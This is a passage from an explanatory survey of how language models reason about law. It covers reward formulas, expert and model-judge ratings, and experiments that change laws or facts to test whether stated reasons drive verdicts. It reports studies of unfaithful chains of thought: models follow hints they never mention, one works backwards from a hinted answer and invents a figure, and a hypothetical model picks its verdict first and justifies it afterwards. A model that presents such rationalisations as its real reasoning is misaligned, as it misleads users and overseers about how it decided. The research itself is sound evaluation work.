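A program measures similarity by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. No term measures whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Overlap in wording is also a poor test of whether the conclusion is right. One of the user questions concerns a company that did not pay an employee's social insurance. Suppose the reference answer is "The company must pay the insurance", and the model writes "The company need not pay the insurance". The model's answer contains five of the reference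 answer's six words but means the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues used overlap scores in the evaluation as well. The table gives ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference answer, for versions of the model Qwen2-7B. Each test has 500 questions:

| Version | Bar exam questions | Questions from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved law, no further training | 22.8 | 10.5 |
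| Training on free-form reasoning | 27.1 | 17.5 |
| SyLeR without rewards for the premises | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| Full SyLeR | 29.6 | 21.1 |

Rewarding the premises improved the scores by one or two points. Better premises may have led to better conclusions, but premises full of statutory language could also have raised the overlap directly if the comparison covered the whole response. These scores are not the percentage of questions that SyLeR answered correctly.

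The second project, Juris Policy Optimization, returns to Chinese criminal cases. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, train models to write four sections, which extract the facts, analyse the statute, determine the charge and predict the sentence. This is close to a syllogism, except that the facts come first and the conclusion has two parts. A larger model wrote the training examples for about 240,000 recent cases, again with access to the correct judgment. Reinforcement learning followed on about 9,700 cases, with this reward:

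reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy covers the articles, the charge and the sentence, as well as the required output format. If the court imposed 12 months and the model predicts 10, the sentence part is e^(−3 × 2/12), or about 0.61 out of 1. The structure term checks that all four sections are present and long enough. The consistency term averages three scores:

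- **Facts and articles:** how probable the predicted articles are, according to a simple statistical model that uses the words in the case file.
- **Articles and charge:** whether a table compiled from the training data links the predicted articles to the predicted charge.
- **Charge and sentence:** how typical the predicted sentence is for that charge.

The consistency scores use the model's final answers, not its arguments for them. If the model predicts Article 263, robbery and four years in prison, it gets the same consistency score whether its statutory analysis explains coercion or mistakenly discusses theft. The structure term would not detect the mistake either, because it measures only presence and length. The formula therefore measures less than the word "consistency" implies, although Kang and colleagues describe the scores as approximations that do not fully capture legal reasoning.

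The training improved predictions considerably. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,396 new cases. The scores for articles and charges run from 0 to 1, and both wrong and missing answers lower them. The sentence score works like the sentence part of the reward.

| Version | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.618 | 0.573 | 0.211 |
| After training on the written examples | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.422 |
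| Full training with free-form reasoning | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.503 |
| Full training with four sections | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.551 |

Most of the improvement also appears with free-form reasoning, so it seems to come from training on so many cases. The four sections add about 0.02 to the charge score and 0.05 to the sentence score. The format alone may not explain these gains, because Kang and colleagues also adapted the reward to each format.

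The consistency score rose from 0.681 after training on the written examples to 0.806 after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because reinforcement learning had rewarded that same score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores for articles, charges and sentences as their main evidence.

They also report that their larger model at first wrote explanations that worked backwards from the known verdict. Instructing it to reason forwards from the facts raised the trained model's sentence score only from 0.522 to 0.551, but made a much larger difference in a separate test with edited facts. Sentence scores can therefore miss most of the difference between two ways of training a model to explain itself.

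General models have improved so much that accuracy figures from 2023 do not show how well current systems perform. On CAIL2018, text-davinci-003 named about 30 per cent of the charges correctly. Kang and colleagues later measured a charge score of 0.875 on CAIL2018 for DeepSeek-V3.2, without any training on their cases. The difference between the two measures is too small to explain the gap.

### Why a gain in accuracy has several possible causes

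If Jiang and Yang's gain of 32 cases was not luck, the syllogistic prompt must have changed the verdict in at least 32 cases. The written rule may have caused these changes, but something else in the prompt or the response may have caused them instead. The words "law article" in the prompt could have steered the model towards legal terms before it wrote anything. The format could have limited it to one charge. Writing more text before the answer also gives the model more computation steps, whatever the text contains. All of these explanations are consistent with the 548 correct answers.

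High accuracy also does not show that a model used the reasoning it wrote down. The model in the Eastgate example would score well on files from its own city. If it added a well-written syllogism each time, it would earn high rewards under SyLeR and Juris Policy Optimization too, because neither reward formula checks how the model reached the charge.

Newer models score nearly the same with IRAC and plain prompts, possibly because they apply the rule correctly with both but write out the steps only with IRAC. The similar scores therefore don't show that the models ignore the rules they write down. To find out whether a stated rule about robbery affected the verdict, a researcher has to change the rule, keep the facts the same and see whether the verdict changes.

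## How legal experts rate the reasoning that models write

A lawyer can read a model's argument and judge whether it states the right rule, applies it to the right facts and leaves out anything important. Accuracy scores measure none of this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and the quality of the argument for the same answers, and found little relation between the two.

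### Three prompts for freedom-of-expression cases

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on 30 recent cases of the European Court of Human Rights. All concerned Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. For each case, the model received the Court's summary of the facts and national law, plus a list of the precedents the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court found a violation.

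States may restrict expression under certain conditions, which the Court checks in four steps:

1. **Interference:** Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. **Lawfulness:** Did the interference have a basis in national law? If not, there is a violation.
3. **Legitimate aim:** Did it serve one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as national security or the protection of other people's reputation? If not, there is a violation.
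4. **Necessity:** Was it necessary in a democratic society? This requires a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons, and a measure no more restrictive than it has to be. If any of these is missing, there is a violation.

The first three steps resemble short legal syllogisms. The fourth requires the Court to weigh competing interests, so most of the reasoning goes into establishing the premises.

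The plain prompt asked only for an assessment by the Court's standards. The expert prompt set out the four steps. The guide prompt had the model derive its own list of steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10 and then apply them.

Three senior law students with training in the Court's case law compared the answers with the Court's own reasoning. They noted whether each step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. Their ratings cover 22 of the 30 cases. Three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated the answers by the same criteria.

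### Better ratings without better predictions

| Prompt | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (model judges) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.95 | 3.61 | 18 of 22 |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 17 of 22 |
| Official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 17 of 22 |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | 17 of 22 |

All three students and all three model judges ranked the prompts in the same order. The expert prompt also produced the shortest answers, so length does not explain its higher ratings. But it listed the same four steps of the legal test that the raters scored, so it gave the model the marking criteria. Even with the plain prompt, the students found about 96 per cent of the steps in the model's answers, and lawfulness was the step most often missing.

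The higher ratings did not come with more accurate predictions. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always answers "violation" would be right 77 per cent of the time, and the expert prompt did no better. However, with only five cases in which the Court found no violation, the test was unlikely to detect a modest improvement.

Raina and colleagues also checked whether the ratings of 60 answers were related to the accuracy of their predictions. Average comprehensiveness was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship. If the answers were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The uncertainty is greater than that because the answers share 22 cases. A strong connection is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

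The study covers one model and one article of the Convention. About half of the cases appeared before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may include some of the judgments.

### A complete argument with a vague conclusion

In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a man serving a sentence for belonging to a terrorist organisation complained that his prison had withheld 61 pages of internet printouts sent by his wife. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises for an injured ankle and material for a real-estate management course. The prison did not discuss their content and relied on an earlier decision about the general risks of printouts.

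The Court found no violation in April 2025. Neither side disputed that the refusal had a legal basis, and the refusal served to protect security and prevent crime. On necessity, the Court reasoned that nobody checks printouts before publication, as publishers and regulators typically do with books. Large bundles could hide messages, and reading them all could overwhelm prison staff. Prisoners also had other ways to obtain publications.

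GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts. With the expert prompt, its answer had a section for each of the four steps. According to the section on lawfulness, the prison had cited a statute, but the prison's reasoning was generic and inconsistent, which "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". The answer then moved on to legitimate aim and necessity without settling whether the interference was lawful. Raina and colleagues object that the Court always reaches a firm conclusion on this point. If the interference was unlawful, the model should have predicted a violation for that reason.

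The model also gave weight to a Turkish judge's ruling that the prison had acted unlawfully by withholding printouts without examining them. That ruling concerned an earlier letter from the man's sister, but the Court's reasoning under Article 10 dealt with the wife's printouts. The Court also has to make its own assessment, whatever the national courts decided. The model's answer on necessity missed the practical burden on the prison and scored only 2.

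Some of this happened because the model did not receive the parties' submissions, so it had no information showing that they agreed on the legal basis. Tergek's lawyer could also reasonably have made the model's main argument, that a prison should look at documents before refusing them. Raina and colleagues rated the prediction and the argument separately because an argument can be reasonable even when the prediction is wrong.

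The expert prompt, as printed in the study, reverses the rule for the fourth step. It calls for a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not. In *Tergek*, the model found the interference unnecessary and still predicted a violation, as the law requires. If the model received this wording, it did not follow the stated rule or mention the discrepancy in its answer, which gives a small clue about what it relied on. Had it followed the rule literally, it would have predicted no violation and matched the Court's result by accident.

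### Scores based on experts' reasoning traces

A single rating for each step depends heavily on the rater's judgment. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed comparison using 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading from the securities regulator, prosecutors and courts. Legal experts designed a template for the reasoning in these decisions, following the IRAC order that other researchers have used as a prompt. Annotators, with help from a language model, then recorded each decision in about 43 fields, such as dates, amounts and descriptions of events.

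The benchmark, called MSLR, gives each model two scores. The first, IRAC Recall, is the average percentage of the recorded fields that the model's analysis matches. A model that matches 30 of a decision's 43 fields has a recall of about 70 per cent for that decision. For the second, DeepSeek-R1 grades the logical coherence of each analysis as A, B or C, worth 100, 50 and 0 points.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with an expert-designed chain of thought. The latter led the model through how the inside information arose, whether the person knew of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. The table shows the scores of five of the 19 models, with the plain prompt first and the expert's steps second:

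| Model | IRAC Recall | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-LLM | 45.9 → 52.6 | 27.7 → 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 → 71.8 | 68.5 → 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 72.5 → 70.1 | 69.7 → 55.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7 → 55.5 | 93.7 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 → 58.6 | 94.8 → 62.7 |

The expert's steps improved both scores for all four models specialised in law and for most general ones. They lowered both scores for four of the seven models trained to reason before answering, including the last three in the table. Experts who read the answers found that the imposed order led these models to misapply legal provisions and invent parts of the analysis. Prompts that let each model plan its own steps worked better.

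GPT-5.4 also reasons before answering, yet the expert's steps improved its ratings in the Article 10 study. Newer models may be better at following an outline. But the two studies also differ in field of law and scoring, so comparing them can't show whether that explains the different results.

With the plain prompt, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90 for coherence but matched only about two-thirds of the experts' fields. A coherent analysis can therefore omit much of what the decision relied on. The coherence scores should also be treated with some caution because DeepSeek-R1 graded its own answers and gave them the highest score. The model with the best recall, o1-mini, scored 25 points lower for coherence.

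### Whether a model can replace the human rater

Expert ratings are expensive, so many researchers have a language model do the grading. The MSLR results support this practice, since legal experts and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on 88 per cent of the grades for 380 analyses. In the Article 10 study, by contrast, the three model judges' ratings of comprehensiveness correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average rating.

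The texts probably explain part of the difference. The 380 analyses came from 19 models, some of them very weak, and the graders only had to sort them into three classes. The Article 10 answers all came from one strong model and mostly received a 4 or 5, so they are hard to rank.

The students also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. For comprehensiveness it was 0.09, even though 87 per cent of the ratings were within one point of each other. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student's rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

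(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every answer would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 (√0.23) with the students' average, so the best model judge's 0.33 is not as weak as it looks.

The model judges, with an alpha of 0.41, agreed with each other more than the students did. Raina and colleagues attribute this to a pattern that the models share, and warn that consistent ratings are not necessarily valid. In contrast, *Magis-Bench* (2026) reports that four model judges ranked the tested models almost identically, and interprets this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality.

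A Thai experiment shows how model judges can agree with one another and still miss a view that a qualified examiner holds. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but did not cite the decisive provision, an exception for people who act in good faith. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The official grading rules did not cover this situation. None of the 26 models reproduced the strict examiner's marks, and 22 gave marks close to the lenient ones.

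In syllogistic terms, these answers had a correct conclusion but lacked the major premise that supported it. Whether that omission is minor or fatal matters a great deal for explanations. Experts differ on this, but a developer who relied on model judges would hardly notice the disagreement. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners agreed with each other as well as three leading models did.

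Models that grade legal writing can also score it far too high. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote a judgment for the entrance exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examiners gave them 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o, which had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave the same texts 88, 90 and 85. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave every text 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every text 28. The judgments at first seemed legally valid to the examiners, who found the faults only when they read more closely.

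This test used a single exam case and models that are now outdated. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, got better results using a newer model as the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and a detailed marking scheme for German case solutions. German law students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude, which is the German version of the syllogism. The marking scheme scores these steps separately because fluent writing can hide a missing application step. The model's grades correlated at 0.76 with those of human reviewers.

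Human grades also vary from grader to grader. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale, where 4 is a pass. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. The results of a study with one or two raters may therefore depend as much on the raters as on the model.

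### Reasoning that the user pays for but cannot read

Before writing its assessment, GPT-5.4 generates a separate chain of thought that OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI charges for it by the token, a word or part of a word. Raina and colleagues could therefore see how long it was, but not what it contained:

| Prompt | Hidden tokens per case | Visible tokens per case | Cases with no summary of the hidden reasoning |
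|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert's four steps | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Official guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

With every prompt, the hidden reasoning was longer than the assessment. OpenAI sometimes provides a short summary of it, but the summary may be inaccurate and was often empty. The researchers therefore rated only the visible assessment, and likened the hidden reasoning to a student's notes or the Court's private deliberations. They acknowledge that the reasons stated in even a fluent assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision.

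Access to the hidden text would not fully solve this problem, because a chain of thought can also be unfaithful, but it could expose some discrepancies. For example, a reader might find the verdict "violation" already decided in the first line of the hidden text, although the visible assessment presented it as the result of four careful steps.

Even higher ratings would not show how a model produced its answer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American professors compared anonymous answers to students' questions about contract law. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75 per cent of the time. They flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful, and 12.1 per cent of the professors' answers. This is good evidence that the AI answers were convincing and mostly sound, but the professors had no information about how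 the models had produced them.

Suppose a model always decides on "violation" before considering the facts, then writes the best four-step argument it can for that verdict. It would be right in 17 of the 22 Article 10 cases. Its arguments could also earn a 4.45 for comprehensiveness, because raters would find the four steps they were looking for. The ratings could not distinguish this model from one that worked through the steps before reaching its verdict. Ratings can show that an explanation is plausible and complete, but not that it is faithful, because faithfulness depends on facts about the model that raters do not see.

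### Extracted passages that lawyers could not use

Lawyers may find explanations useless even when the method that produces them takes the model's behaviour into account. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* tested two such methods on a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The classifier does not output reasons, so the methods select passages from the facts of the case to explain its prediction.

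The first method, MaRC, hides parts of the text and searches for a small set of passages that preserves the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when removed. The second, ISR, scores the words in several ways and, for each case, keeps the selection whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

One legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases by hand. A second expert read only the passages selected by the first expert and by each method, then judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one. The passages from ISR met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC met neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. The first expert had selected whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which preserved the order of events.

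The researchers also measured faithfulness by checking how the classifier's confidence changed when it received only the selected passages, or everything except them. On two scales where higher is better, MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen passages. MaRC did best on these measures, but a lawyer usually found its explanations inadequate.

The failure rates are rough because they come from only ten cases and one expert's judgments. The faithfulness scores are also uncertain. In another test, the researchers removed the words that each method ranked as most important and retrained the classifier. ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best method. If the faithfulness scores are right, some of the fragments were unconvincing because the classifier actually relied on scraps of text that no court could cite as a reason.

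## Experiments that change the law or the facts and watch the verdict

A researcher can test whether a stated rule affects a model's verdict by changing the rule and running the model again. In the case of the 840-yuan phone, A is guilty under Article 263, which sets no minimum value for basic robbery. The researcher could tell the model that the article applies only to property worth at least 1,000 yuan, without changing the facts. A model that applies this rule has to acquit A of robbery. If it still convicts A, its verdict did not depend on the rule.

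### When the verdict should change

Some changes to a case should leave the verdict alone, a relation that Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call an invariance. Others should change it in a specific way, which they call an equivariance. If x is the input, f the model and g the researcher's change, the two relations are:

- Invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)
- Equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change that the output should undergo

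The phone case allows tests of both kinds:

| Change | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The file names a different police station | Still robbery | The verdict depends on something legally irrelevant |
| Article 263 has new wording but the same meaning | Still robbery | The verdict depends on the wording |
| Article 263 requires at least 1,000 yuan | Not robbery | The verdict does not depend on the stated rule |
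| A finds the phone on a bench | Not robbery | The verdict does not depend on the stated facts |

Passing such a test proves less than failing it. If the verdict changes correctly when the rule does, the rule in the prompt affected the verdict, but the model's written argument may not have. The model could have reached "not robbery" as soon as it processed the new rule, and then generated a syllogism to match.

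### Influences missing from the written reasoning

Researchers first ran experiments of this kind on general questions, and Barez and colleagues review the results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answers and included no reference to the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and found that models sometimes still reached the correct answer, so the faulty step evidently did not determine it.

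Later models' explanations still leave out influences on their answers. Chen and colleagues added a hint such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, usually adopted the suggested answer but acknowledged the hint only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal computations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. The model in the Eastgate example does something similar when it invents an act of coercion to support its verdict of robbery.

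Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint experiments can overstate the problem, because an explanation that omits one influence may still describe others correctly. Barez and colleagues accept this point but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They still find chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but object to treating them as explanations without further tests. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 sampled papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025 relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked. The same was true of three of the 13 papers on law and finance, but 13 papers are too few to show how common the practice is in law.

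### Seven models and a different article

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied this method to legal citations. They required seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to reason step by step, name the law they relied on and end with a verdict. The researchers then replaced the law, kept the facts and ran each model again. They call the share of cases in which the verdict changed "verdict-swap sensitivity". Most figures come from 30 cases per model.

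| Material | What the model decides | What the researchers replace | Verdict-swap sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Whether the facts violate an article | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | Whether an opinion belongs to an area of law | Criminal procedure with economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Whether the contract contains an obligation | A duty to give notice of forced disclosure with a ban on solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
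| CaseHOLD (US precedents) | Which of five statements is the holding of a cited case | The name of the case with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers, but Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming a law is a poor indicator of whether the verdict depends on that law.

They illustrate the method with a prisoner whose private medical correspondence the prison staff read without consent. Article 8, on private life, also covers correspondence. Reading the letters is an interference, and if the prison cannot justify it, the syllogism ends in a violation. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Reading someone's letters is normally not severe enough to count, so with the same facts the syllogism ends in no violation. A model could give four pairs of verdicts:

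| Under Article 8 | Under Article 3 | Does the verdict change? | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | No violation | Yes | Both |
| Violation | Violation | No | Article 8 only |
| No violation | No violation | No | Article 3 only |
| No violation | Violation | Yes | Neither |

Verdict-swap sensitivity counts the first and last rows alike, so a model that got both questions wrong would look as sensitive as one that got both right.

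A second pair of laws for each court gave similar results. Replacing Article 6 (fair trial) with Article 14 (discrimination) changed between 46.4 and 65.5 per cent of verdicts. For the Supreme Court, replacing the First Amendment with civil rights changed between 33.3 and 56.7 per cent.

Neither size nor legal training had a consistent effect. Llama-3.3-70B, by far the largest model, changed its verdict in 40 per cent of the Article 8 cases, within the range of the smaller models, but had the highest rate for the Supreme Court. Legal-Δ-14B, which was trained for legal reasoning with reinforcement learning, was no more sensitive than the general models taken together. This result is less certain because the original base model was not public, so Sadhu and colleagues had to apply the published training changes to a similar model.

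The study also tried to measure when each model's verdict became fixed. After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers converted the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next word and checked which verdict had the highest probability. They defined the point of commitment as the first sentence after which that verdict no longer changed.

In the European Court cases, no model committed to a verdict before it first named the article. This may reflect how the measurement worked. Models usually named the article in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence, so the method could not detect an earlier decision.

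How often a model repeated the article's name after committing was not a good guide to its sensitivity either. In the Article 8 cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict most often (58.6 per cent) but repeated the name in only a third of its answers, while Qwen3-14B changed its verdict least often (31.0 per cent) but repeated the name in 70 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues hypothesise that models may name the law as an opening formality and then decide mainly from the facts. In a separate test, text inserted into the case facts also influenced the models' verdicts.

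### Unchanged verdicts that are correct

The same facts can lead to the same verdict under two laws. If guards had also beaten the prisoner, the correct answer would be "violation" under both articles, so a model that changed its verdict when the article changed would be wrong.

The overall figure can be misleading, as the contract results show. In 18 of the 30 contracts, the correct answer was the same for both obligations. A perfect model would therefore have changed its answer in only the other 12, giving a sensitivity of 40 per cent. All the models scored higher than this. Three of them changed 13 answers each: eight of the 12 that should have changed and five of the 18 that should not have.

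Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity only in cases where the correct answers differ, so that a perfect model would score 100 per cent. On the contracts, sensitivity rose for every model, to between 50.0 and 66.7 per cent. They drew new samples for the two courts, and sensitivity rose for three of the five models on each. It ranged from 21.4 to 53.3 per cent on the European cases and from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent on the American ones.

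These rates sound low, but ordinary mistakes also reduce them. Suppose a model answers a proportion a of questions correctly, and its mistakes under the two laws are unrelated. When the correct answers differ, its verdict changes if it gets both right or both wrong:

expected sensitivity = a² + (1 − a)²

A model with 76.7 per cent accuracy would have an expected sensitivity of 0.588 + 0.054, or about 64 per cent. A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent. The table compares this estimate, based on each model's reported accuracy, with its sensitivity in cases where the correct answers differ:

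| Model | European Court: expected / observed | US Supreme Court: expected / observed | Contracts: expected / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% / 48% | 72% / 33% | 64% / 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% / 52% | 61% / 37% | 61% / 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% / 53% | 87% / 52% | 51% / 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% / 21% | 61% / 47% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56% / 43% | 72% / 67% | 64% / 67% |

On the contracts, the observed rates are close to the estimates. The models may have considered each obligation separately and made their usual number of mistakes, so these results are little evidence that they ignored the obligation they named. On the court cases, all ten rates are lower than estimated. The models apparently tended to give the same facts the same verdict whichever law the question named, which supports the researchers' conclusion better than the original percentages do. The estimates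 are rough because the accuracy figures come from the first law only, and the court figures also come from different samples of cases.

Models also change their verdicts for no legal reason. When the researchers reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts changed. Replacing the article changed more verdicts than rewording did for every model, so the law in the question had some effect beyond that of the wording.

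Another comparison used a made-up article. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B changed their verdicts more often for this than for the real Article 3. Half the cases in the sample involved a real violation of Article 8, and a model that correctly assumed nobody can violate a non-existent article would change its verdict in exactly those cases. Qwen3-14B's rate of 51.7 per cent could therefore be sensible behaviour rather than instability.

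The CaseHOLD figures are the weakest evidence of unfaithfulness. Replacing a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" left the surrounding text and all five possible holdings in place, so the correct answer stayed the same. A lawyer who could identify the holding from the text would not change the answer either. Qwen3-8B's sensitivity of zero therefore shows that the name was unnecessary, but the model may still have read the precedent's content carefully.

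The samples are also small. The 95 per cent interval for Qwen3-14B on Article 8 runs from 13.8 to 48.3 per cent. For a model that changed eight of the 12 relevant contract answers, an exact interval would run from about 35 to 90 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues also compared the models in 30 pairings, and only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore cannot establish which model relies most on the law.

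Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 also changes the question, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. A model might associate "private letters" with Article 8 and "beating" with Article 3, and so change its verdict correctly without applying either rule. To distinguish this from legal reasoning, a researcher needs to change a rule's content but keep its name.

### Amended statutes

Legislatures often change the law, and *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses such changes to build a test from Thai court decisions. In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. When the Supreme Court decided the case in 2014, the law did not allow siblings to inherit the money, but a 2015 amendment added them to the list of heirs. A model correctly rejected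 the sister's claim when given the old text and accepted it when given the new one.

The researchers gave 13 open-weight models either the law in force on the date of the decision or the current text, and graded the answers from 0 to 10 with the Thai bar exam's marking scheme. The current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points in 428 questions where the amendment had changed a rule, and made no difference in 331 questions where only the wording had changed. This is the expected pattern if the models respond to the substance of the law. Agreement with the court's verdict changed little, but this alone does not show that the models ignored the amendments, because many amendments probably do not affect the outcome of the particular case.

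In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five systems for legal judgment prediction by making their own revisions to the law. They divided each article of law into parts, such as the act, the conditions and the sentence, altered these in 31 ways, and worked out whether each revision should change the prediction. According to Han and colleagues, the systems were reliable when the prediction should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Language models adapted better only when the revision concerned the sentence, such as a new maximum term. All the systems also did worse on implicit revisions than on explicit ones, which suggests that they may rely on keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes the failures as a return to outdated legal concepts from the training data.

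The informative tests are those that require a different verdict, because a system that gives the same verdict however the law or the facts are revised will pass all the others.

Newer models do better, but still make mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, tested decisions on Chinese environmental violations, including some with the same facts under an original and an altered provision. On this task, GPT-5.5 scored 76.9 out of 100, and the five leading models scored between 69.9 and 77.6. In a simulated war crimes appeal, Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. They later varied the legal rule, the sympathy for the parties and the location in a case about a car accident. GPT-5 was legally correct in every version, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*

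These results show that a recent model's verdict follows a change in the law in at least some cases. But the experiments compared verdicts or graded whole answers, and none tested whether the model's written reasons had produced its verdict.

### Irrelevant facts that change the sentence

A verdict can depend on the law and also on facts that courts are legally required to ignore. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, looked for such facts in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They defined 65 attributes, including the defendant's sex, wealth and sexual orientation, the judge's age, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online. They changed one attribute at a time and had models predict the sentence again. Where an attribute can be legally relevant to a crime, as a defendant's occupation may be to taking bribes, they excluded that crime.

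They created 177,100 versions of the facts and tested 16 models. On average, changing an attribute changed the prediction in more than 15 per cent of judgments, even with randomness set to its minimum. Some of these changes may still be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts, so inconsistency does not prove bias.

To separate the two, Hu and colleagues tested whether each attribute shifted sentences in a consistent direction. They compared versions of the same case, so differences between crimes could not explain the result. With 96 attribute values and a 10 per cent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about ten apparent effects. Of the 15 models tested at the low-randomness setting, 14 had more effects than chance was likely to produce. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten of 13 models, but the victim's age in only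 one.

The effects often resembled those that earlier studies had found in human courts. When the defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences and defendants from rural areas received longer ones. More accurate models also tended to be more biased, perhaps because a model that imitates past judgments well also learns their biases.

A higher court may influence the model's output because of a correlation. Serious cases usually go to higher courts, so a model could learn to associate these courts with long sentences and then add prison time even when the crime is the same. This is the Eastgate problem with a real attribute. If the model's explanation for the longer sentence included only the seriousness of the crime, it would omit the effect of the court.

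However, Hu and colleagues did not test explanations or systematically try chain-of-thought prompts. Most of their models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. The one reasoning model they tested, from DeepSeek, did not show significantly fewer problems. The study gives good reason to suspect that many legal explanations would be incomplete, but it does not measure how often a syllogistic prompt would hide or prevent the bias.

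### True reasons that do not help the applicant

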